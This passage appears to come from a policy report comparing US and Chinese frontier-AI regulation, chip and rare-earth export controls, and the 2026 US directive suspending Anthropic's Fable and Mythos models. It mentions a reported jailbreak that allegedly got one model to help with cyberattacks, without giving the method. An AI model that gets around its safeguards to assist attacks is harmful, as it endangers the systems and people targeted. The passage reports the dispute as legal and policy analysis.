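New York fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's maximum, and up to $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a company with revenue of $500 million, so publicity and the risk of lawsuits may do more than the fines to make developers comply. The New York deadlines and thresholds come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

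None of the three laws works like the Chinese filing system. California requires a developer to publish its risk report by the time it releases the model, but no official has to approve the report first. The Illinois audits will add an outside check, but they will cover the developer once a year rather than each model before release.

Congress could still override these laws. In July 2026 two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and would stop states from imposing new duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced in November that a new version would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That change may appeal to the Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November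 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without the Republican co-sponsor. President Trump, however, ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

### A frank chatbot and a bland code checker

Suppose a start-up builds a small chatbot that openly discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and criticises Communist Party leaders. It cannot write working code and can provide very little information about biology.

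In China, the start-up could not lawfully offer the chatbot to the public. The chatbot would need a filing because it could influence public opinion, and its political answers would probably make it fail the assessment. Even if only 5% of the sampled answers broke the rules, which would pass the 90% test, Article 4 would still ban those answers. If the start-up launched without filing, regulators could order it to stop. A university could use the same model internally for research without filing under the 2023 measures.

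In the United States, the start-up could simply release it. The model is far too small to fall under the state laws and lacks the hacking ability that would interest the NSA. The First Amendment would also make it very hard for any government to ban a chatbot for its political content. Federal agencies might not buy it, though, because a July 2025 order directs them to choose ideologically neutral language models. American officials therefore do sometimes judge a model's politics when deciding what to buy.

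Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that avoids politics altogether and is extremely good at finding software flaws. The model could help a bank fix its systems or help a criminal steal from the bank.

In China, the model might pass easily. If the company offers it as a general chatbot, the company must file, but the standard tests check for banned content, and the model produces very little of that. If the company sells it only to security firms, it may not need to file at all, since the 2023 measures cover services to the public. The Cybersecurity Law would still apply to anyone who used the model to break into a network. Hogue-Spears argues that regulators could add hacking tests to the existing filing without a new legal theory, though they would need new standards for what triggers a review and what evidence developers must submit. That seems right, but writing a good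 test of hacking ability is hard, and Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China was behind the United States in evaluating such risks.

The American review is designed for this kind of model, but the company can decline to take part. Training the model used less than a third of the computing in SB 53's threshold, so California's duties would not apply unless the company had also trained a larger model. If officials were alarmed, they could still use export controls, as they did in June, but those powers restrict who may receive a model and were not designed to decide whether it is safe for Americans to use.

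### Would regulation hand the race to China?

Many American opponents of regulation argue that safety reviews take time and money, that the American lead is narrow, and that China will not hold its own companies back, so new rules would slow down only the United States. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" in a post quoted by CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. The industry group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

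Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, dispute the claim that China does not regulate AI. China has required security assessments and filings for years, more than 700 models have gone through the process, and Chinese companies have kept improving quickly. They concede that heavy-handed rules can slow a fast-moving field and protect established companies. They note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once argued that American labs could not slow down because China would not, but in June 2026 endorsed binding tests, with government power to block unsafe releases.

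The reply works well against the claim that any review before release would be fatal. A filing in Beijing takes two months on average, longer than the 30 days in the American order. If delays of that size decided the race, Chinese companies would already be at a disadvantage.

Chinese companies' progress under the filing rules is a weaker argument for strict testing of dangerous abilities. The companies have adapted to content reviews, but a thorough test for hacking or weapons knowledge could take much longer and block some of the most valuable models. The filings may also have slowed the companies, since nobody knows how fast they would have moved without them.

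Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, although these were better than domestic ones, and see this as another sign that it is not racing at any cost. But Beijing wanted to push demand towards Chinese chipmakers, and a government that expected a long race and did not trust its rival to keep selling might make the same choice. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China still gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

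## Controls on chips, rented computing power and rare earths

Both governments have much more practice at controlling goods than at controlling AI models. The United States restricts exports of the chips that companies use to train large models. China restricts exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in electric motors, missile guidance systems and advanced chips. Each government first controlled goods leaving its own territory and later extended its rules to what foreign companies make and do elsewhere. Under the November 2026 remote-access rule, an operator in Malaysia may need an American licence to rent computing power to a Chinese customer, even though the chips do not move.

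### How a chip comes under American control

The EAR cover all goods, software and technical knowledge in the United States, and they continue to cover American goods abroad. They also cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25%. Lawyers call this the de minimis rule.

For AI chips, the foreign direct product rule matters more. It covers certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Because TSMC's factories use American tools, a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. Building the chip into a foreign server does not remove the control (National Law Review, 2026).

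BIS decides which chips are powerful enough to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It can do about twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP. A chip maker therefore can't avoid the limit by quoting the chip's speed at a different bit length.

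### The chip rules from 2022 to early 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the American effort to restrict China's access to advanced chips to 2018. The first broad control on AI chips, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections but nearly the same computing power. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under control.

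The 2023 rule also introduced a headquarters test, which requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter therefore needs a licence to send these chips to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* describes this as an attempt to stop companies from embargoed countries from setting up servers in third countries to train AI. BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether the test still applied worldwide, but BIS confirmed in June 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026).

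The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with easier terms for 18 close partners and limits on how much computing power many other countries could import. A customer could still have bought the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year (26.9 million TPP) without a licence. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced shortly before then that it would not enforce the rule.

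Meanwhile, Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP is only about 15% of the H100's, but it has faster memory, which makes it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were questioning Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraging companies from buying it.

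The next change allowed sales of a much more powerful chip, the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for chips like it with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to qualify. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit at 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200 is well over it at about 36,000.

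The rule caps sales of each product to China at half the volume sold in the United States and requires exporters to check who will use the chips remotely. It applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through American customs on their way to China. A 25% tariff announced the same week gives the US government a share of the revenue. The tariff is hard to reconcile with a strict security rationale, since it doesn't make the chips less useful to an army. A defender could answer that the volume cap limits the danger and that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

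### The November 2026 remote-access rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could often rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand moved from China to neighbouring countries as the controls tightened, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. Some of these chips were probably then smuggled into China, but many stayed in local data centres that sold computing time to Chinese customers.

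The new rule covers this rental business by controlling how people use the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum for all the chips involved) to companies that meet the headquarters test. A supplier also counts as knowing this if it is aware that it is very likely.

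An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between two buildings. BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centres" that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. The law firms differ slightly on whose computing power counts. WilmerHale adds up what all Chinese and other restricted companies receive at a centre, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends keeping a total for each customer group. An operator with ten small Chinese customers could need a licence under the first reading but not the second, so adding them together is safer.

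The supplier must obtain the data centre's checks on its clients, including whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control any of them. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the problem. The rule also covers indirect arrangements, such as a Japanese firm that rents chips to train a model for a company in Shanghai.

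These obligations continue after delivery. Suppose a data centre buys chips for European customers and two years later starts renting them to a Chinese company. If the rental takes it over the threshold, the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for most direct sales to China. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting a B200 in Thailand than of buying one.

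The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend things, such as the software that chooses the next video in an app, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could use the exemption for its video rankings but not for a chatbot, because it excludes anything that generates new content. Katten warns that BIS's introduction to the rule suggests that ranking and recommendation systems will need a licence after 90 days, which seems to contradict the exemption. BIS should clarify this.

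The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to chips installed in the United States. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it, although other American laws might still apply.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of their use. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach prohibited users. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends monthly reports, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Microsoft would still need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers there.

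Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as one of the added destinations, with an exception for transactions involving only approved organisations. This continues existing policy. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* explains that an earlier rule improved the country's general export status but kept the licence requirement for most advanced chips.

Another part of the rule concerns chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. It gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled data-centre chip. This also affects companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for designers in countries such as Israel, unless BIS has already approved them.

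### What 12 million TPP can do

One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

This is a small cluster by current standards. A well-run training job gets about 40% of an H100's peak performance, or 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. The whole cluster would provide

758 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.03 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

At that speed, a training run the size of the largest Chinese ones, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would take

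(2 × 10^25) ÷ (3.03 × 10^17) ≈ 6.6 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years and a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Using newer chips makes little difference, because a company would reach the threshold with only 334 B200s. Doing most of the training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the times.

No serious developer would wait two years to train a model that competitors could match in months, so the threshold is well below what a company would need to train a leading model from scratch. It still allows plenty of other work. The insulin agent from the earlier example needed 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which this cluster could provide in about four hours. A company could also use the chips to adapt an existing model or answer customers' questions.

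WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much without a licence. BIS says it wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips. If that were the only aim, a limit several times higher would probably be enough. A low limit makes more sense if BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, or expects companies to split their orders.

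Splitting orders could get around the limit to some extent. Ten contracts just under the limit, with ten unrelated operators, would provide enough computing for a 10^26 FLOP run in a little over a year. However, the chips training a single model have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites well enough for that might turn them into linked data centres. It would be easier to use the ten clusters for ten separate jobs.

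### Does BIS have the authority?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The argument is that a Chinese company that needs a licence to buy a chip should not be able to get the same benefit by renting one. BIS has long controlled goods according to their use, for example when a buyer wants ordinary equipment for a weapons programme. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's use, so BIS has some textual support for requiring a licence when a data centre takes on Chinese customers.

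The main objection is that computing time is a service, and the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power mostly over items. BIS took the same view in its earlier advice to cloud companies. Even the conditions on H200 sales, which required much less of data centres, came close to the limits of BIS's mandate, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, but it has not become law and will lapse unless enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

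The rule may be weakest in its treatment of existing contracts. A data centre that was already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies must get a licence by about 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale point out that BIS does not identify which prohibition the operator would be breaking. If the chips arrived lawfully in 2024 and the operator has used them in the same way since, it is hard to see what it has exported or transferred. BIS can still deny the operator more chips, and that threat may be enough to make it comply.

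BIS also claims that some of these contracts were already illegal. The 2023 rule requires a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that this has always covered cases where a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

The two tests can give very different results. In the examples below, all the data centres are outside the United States and use H100s.

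| Data centre | Rented by Chinese companies | New threshold | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips at one site | 700, all by one company | 11.1 million TPP: no licence | 35% of the computing: no licence |
| 2,000 chips at two linked sites | 800, by two companies | 12.7 million TPP: licence needed if BIS adds the customers together | Neither company has more than half: no licence |
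| 100 chips at one site | 60, all by one company | 0.9 million TPP: no licence | 60% of the computing: licence needed |

The third data centre is tiny, but it could raise more legal problems than the others because the 50% test has no minimum size. If BIS is right, its supplier may have broken the law as early as November 2023, when the rule took effect.

Morrison Foerster call these claims about past deals "contestable", which seems fair. In May 2025, BIS published a policy statement that treated training models for Chinese companies in data centres as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). If a licence had already been required whenever a Chinese company was the main user, BIS would have had an obvious reason to mention it. In BIS's favour, the headquarters test was meant to stop Chinese companies from using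 servers abroad, and the word "for" is broad.

A court might not settle the matter soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from much of the usual judicial review of agency rules, so a company may have to wait for BIS to penalise it and then challenge the penalty. Few data-centre operators will want to risk this while they depend on American chips. Companies can send BIS comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, but it applies in the meantime.

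### China's rare-earth controls

China has fewer advanced chips to withhold, but it dominates heavy rare earth processing. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them. The requirement covers exports to all countries and remains in force.

The controls MOFCOM announced on 9 October 2025 went much further. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods, such as magnets, if listed Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1% of their value. A German factory that used $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium in a $1,000 magnet would have needed Beijing's permission to sell it to a customer in France. Under the usual American de minimis rule, the same magnet could contain up to $250 worth of controlled American parts before the EAR applied.

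The Chinese rules also covered goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining or processing rare earths, even if the metals came from outside China. This provision closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports that applicants had to submit all their documents in Chinese.

MOFCOM planned to refuse licences for foreign military users, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would have reviewed some other uses case by case, including making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and AI research with potential military applications. These categories could have covered much of the advanced chip industry. For example, a company making tools for TSMC might have needed Beijing's approval for a magnet inside one of its machines.

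The 50% rule also followed an American model. Ten days earlier, BIS had announced its Affiliates Rule, which extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on certain US lists.

After China announced its October controls, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Both sides backed down after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and MOFCOM suspended its October controls until 10 November 2026. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) interprets China's suspension as a tactical pause that left Beijing's longer-term aims unchanged.

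Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 MOFCOM extended the Chinese suspension to 10 January 2027. The wider trade truce expires on the same day. If MOFCOM does not extend the suspension again, the 0.1% rule and the rest of the October package could come back into effect.

In December 2024, shortly after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) separately banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamonds to the United States. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that MOFCOM has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027. Exporters still need ordinary licences, and a ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

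### Beijing's limits on buying American chips

Beijing has also restricted chip imports, usually without publishing a rule. By November 2025 it had barred China's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to almost nothing. When Washington allowed some H200 sales two months later, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying those too.

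This is effectively an import control. It helps Chinese chip makers but hurts Chinese developers, who may have to use worse chips or rent better ones abroad. The November 2026 rule has made renting harder, so Chinese companies now face restrictions from both governments.

Officials can easily change informal guidance or deny that they gave it. A company subject to such guidance cannot look up a limit on total processing performance (TPP), apply for an exemption or appeal against a refusal. Nvidia had to plan production of the H200 without knowing whether China would let its customers buy the chip, since an American licence did not guarantee Chinese approval.

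### Reach, purpose and predictability

China has copied many American methods, and the two systems now look similar on paper.

| Method | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods containing controlled material | Advanced chips stay under control inside foreign servers, however small their share of the value, if the seller knows of a prohibited data-centre use | Listed goods with at least 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content by value (suspended) |
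| Foreign goods made with national technology | Advanced chips from factories that use American tools or software | Goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology (suspended) |
| Ownership of the customer | Worldwide headquarters test for chips; 50% Affiliates Rule (suspended in November 2025) | 50% rule for companies on control lists (suspended) |
| Use at a distance | Licence for renting out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese and other restricted companies | No equivalent for rare earths |

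American controls currently reach further than China's, because the foreign direct product rule and the headquarters test are in force, while China has suspended its closest equivalents. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American law, because the chips may have been made with American technology without permission. The 0.1% threshold is very low, but the remote-access rule has no minimum for the chips it covers.

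Neither country's stated reasons fully explain its controls. BIS justifies the remote-access rule by citing the risk that China will use American computing power to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or change the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). These are real security concerns, and military and civilian computing are hard to separate. But the headquarters test treats a Chinese company making shopping assistants much like one working for the army, and the government is willing to allow H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue. American politicians also talk openly about staying ahead of China in AI, which is partly a commercial aim.

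Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, similarly defends China's mineral controls, saying in the Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that they protect national security and help prevent international instability. Gallium and some rare earths have military uses, but a ban that appears just after new American chip controls and disappears during trade talks looks more like retaliation and bargaining.

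The American rules are more predictable in their details than the Chinese ones. BIS published a long rule with a numerical threshold, definitions and reporting forms, so a company can work out how many H100s it may rent to Chinese customers. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) suspended six sets of controls in one sentence of *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), and announced the latest extension with hardly any explanation.

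American policy is hard to predict from year to year. BIS spent months preparing the Diffusion Rule and never enforced it. It told companies that cloud computing was outside its rules, then said that some cloud contracts had been illegal since 2023. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without a new public rule. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so its owners need to know the rules for 2029 as well as today's. Chinese policy is no more predictable, since a magnet maker currently has assurances only until 10 January.

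Chinese officials often accuse the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) about that year's US chip controls. WTO rules generally forbid export restrictions but make an exception for essential security interests. China would probably need the same exception to defend many of its own mineral controls.

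In October 2025, China adopted rules regulating foreign goods that contain its materials or depend on its technology, which undermined any objection that other countries have no right to do the same. It has also written its own ownership test, so it cannot easily object to such tests in principle. MOFCOM could reply that it was only responding in kind and suspended its rules quickly, but it suspended them in exchange for concessions and has kept the option of bringing them back.

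China has a stronger case when it argues that particular American rules go further than security requires. The low TPP threshold, the treatment of every Chinese company as a potential military user and the H200 revenue arrangement give that argument some support. China's own conduct does not make those rules more justified. The same objection applies to China's 0.1% threshold, which could have required a civilian manufacturer in Germany to get Beijing's permission to sell a magnet to France.

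## When an AI model counts as an export

Customers abroad can use an AI model without it leaving the country, whereas a chip has to be shipped to them before they can install it. A company can keep the model's weights at home and send only the model's answers. It can also send the weights to a customer, publish them, run them on a server abroad or sell the whole business to a foreign buyer. The United States and China disagree about which of these acts should need a licence.

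The EAR define an export chiefly as sending something out of the United States. China's technology trade regulations cover transfers out of the country through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, according to HK01's *商務部：限制出口電池正極材料製備等技術* (2025). These definitions are easy to apply when someone sends a copy of a model's weights abroad, but much harder to apply when the weights stay in California and a customer in London sends the model a question.

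### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was open to the public, while Mythos went mostly to vetted organisations, according to DW. The two had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

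A foreign person is an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the United States. The directive therefore applied to some of Anthropic's employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the government's account, which came from David Sacks. In that account, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get Fable to help with serious cyberattacks, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique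 had found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the jailbreak was. But Rozenshtein also reports that officials had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities. If that is right, a foreign attacker could have used one of those instead.

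On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions, though Fable remained offline. Anthropic could now give Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of approved organisations at more than 100, made up of US companies and federal agencies.

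The department ended the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and by 1 July Fable was available again worldwide. Anthropic promised to let the government test future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. S&P Global (2026) calls the outcome a partial reversal, but Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the directive as revoked.

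### Was using Fable an export?

The directive, an "is informed" letter, cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which deals with military intelligence, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technology. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce needed to show that the models were technology under the EAR, that access to them was an export, and that these provisions allowed a worldwide restriction.

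Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. BIS was not enforcing any list entry for weights at the time, but this matters little because it can also restrict unlisted items based on who will use them or how. But Anthropic's ordinary customers never receive the weights.

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Giving a French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office access that lets them copy the weights is probably an export to France. The June directive treated a French tourist in San Francisco who asks Fable to correct a spreadsheet the same way, even though the tourist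 learns nothing about the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a tourist who uses Fable has not received a release of technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access is not enough. A Fable user does not see the model's weights, its source code, or how Anthropic designed it. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

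For users abroad, Commerce doesn't need the deemed-export rule, but it does have to identify something controlled that left the country. When they query a model, only the answer crosses the border, not the model's weights. American export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software over the internet. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act because of this gap.

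Commerce would probably reply that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to a release, since a rival can train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. A counterargument in Harvard Law Review draws on ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is converted into object code that a computer can run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answer a release when the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code one.

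The comparison with object code is good but not decisive, because the regulations explicitly exclude object code and have no similar exclusion for AI models. Distillation may also be much easier than reconstructing source code. Still, distillation takes so many questions that Commerce could have targeted the accounts sending them, and the risk of it does not explain why a single question from a tourist is an export.

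Rozenshtein raises another possible argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items, which could include instructions for a controlled hacking tool. Anthropic plainly releases an answer to the person who reads it. But most answers contain no such information, and Lutnick restricted the models rather than a category of answers. Commerce would have to defend the total ban as a precaution, by arguing that Fable's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed on this question of fact.

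Section 744.22 is also an awkward fit. It concerns military-intelligence uses and users connected with certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and Lutnick did not say in his letter which such use the department feared. An ordinary user in a country such as Norway is not an obvious target. Commerce could reply that anyone can open an account under a false name, so only a worldwide requirement would keep the models away from Chinese military intelligence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the June 26 letter mentioned "diversion risks", which is some evidence that officials were thinking along these lines. The risk of false names is a decent argument for making Anthropic check who its customers are, but a less convincing one for cutting off all foreigners, including employees whose identity Anthropic already knew.

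Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the Export Control Reform Act before treating the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. Letters under section 744.22 may not require that review, but the Act has a separate procedure for emerging technology, so his answer does not really address the members' question.

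Harvard Law Review concludes that the government would have had an even weaker legal basis for using its sanctions powers instead. Those powers already restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the emergency-powers law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers might qualify.

Some export lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds its case persuasive. Export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, and if officials believe that foreigners can unlock a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. This is a reasonable view of what the law should allow in an emergency, but it does much less to settle whether "release" already includes answering a prompt, where the critics have the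 better argument. The directive's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees who could access the weights and weakest for foreign customers in the United States.

No court has settled the matter. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that had built its platform on Fable, sued the US government in federal court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

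BIS could therefore try the same thing again. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review in the June executive order. A letter of doubtful legality can still work because the company has to obey it long before a court rules on it.

### The American list entry for model weights

BIS once had a standing rule for exports of AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule. It put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on the control list as entry 4E091. The 4 is the category for computers, and the E stands for technology. A companion rule extended the control to certain weights produced abroad, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

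The entry had large exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. Open-weight models were exempt, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even if they took more than 10^26 operations to train.

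The last exemption makes sense, since guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. It also meant foreign companies could narrow the American control. If a Chinese developer published a model stronger than a closed American one, the American model's weights would no longer need a licence.

This entry controlled copies of the weights. It would not have solved the government's problem in June 2026, because Anthropic's customers were using the models through the company's computers. It would have been useful mainly against someone who tried to move the weights to China.

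BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations after May 2025. Pillsbury describes that month's announcement as a planned rescission, despite the title of Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule's control on model weights, 4E091, was still in the regulations in June 2026, although Harvard Law Review's essay treats it as gone by then.

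BIS deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, about a month after China proposed its own. The timing is probably a coincidence, because BIS had wanted to replace the Diffusion Rule since 2025.

### China's three tests for a large model

In July 2026, news reports described talks in China about limiting foreign access to its leading AI models, though Reuters could not immediately verify one of the reports. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in his opening speech at the 2026 World AI Conference. The October 2026 draft catalogue is a much better guide to what Beijing intends.

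No final version of the draft catalogue had appeared by early December. MOFCOM accepted comments on it until 15 November, and Akin still described it as a proposal on 20 November.

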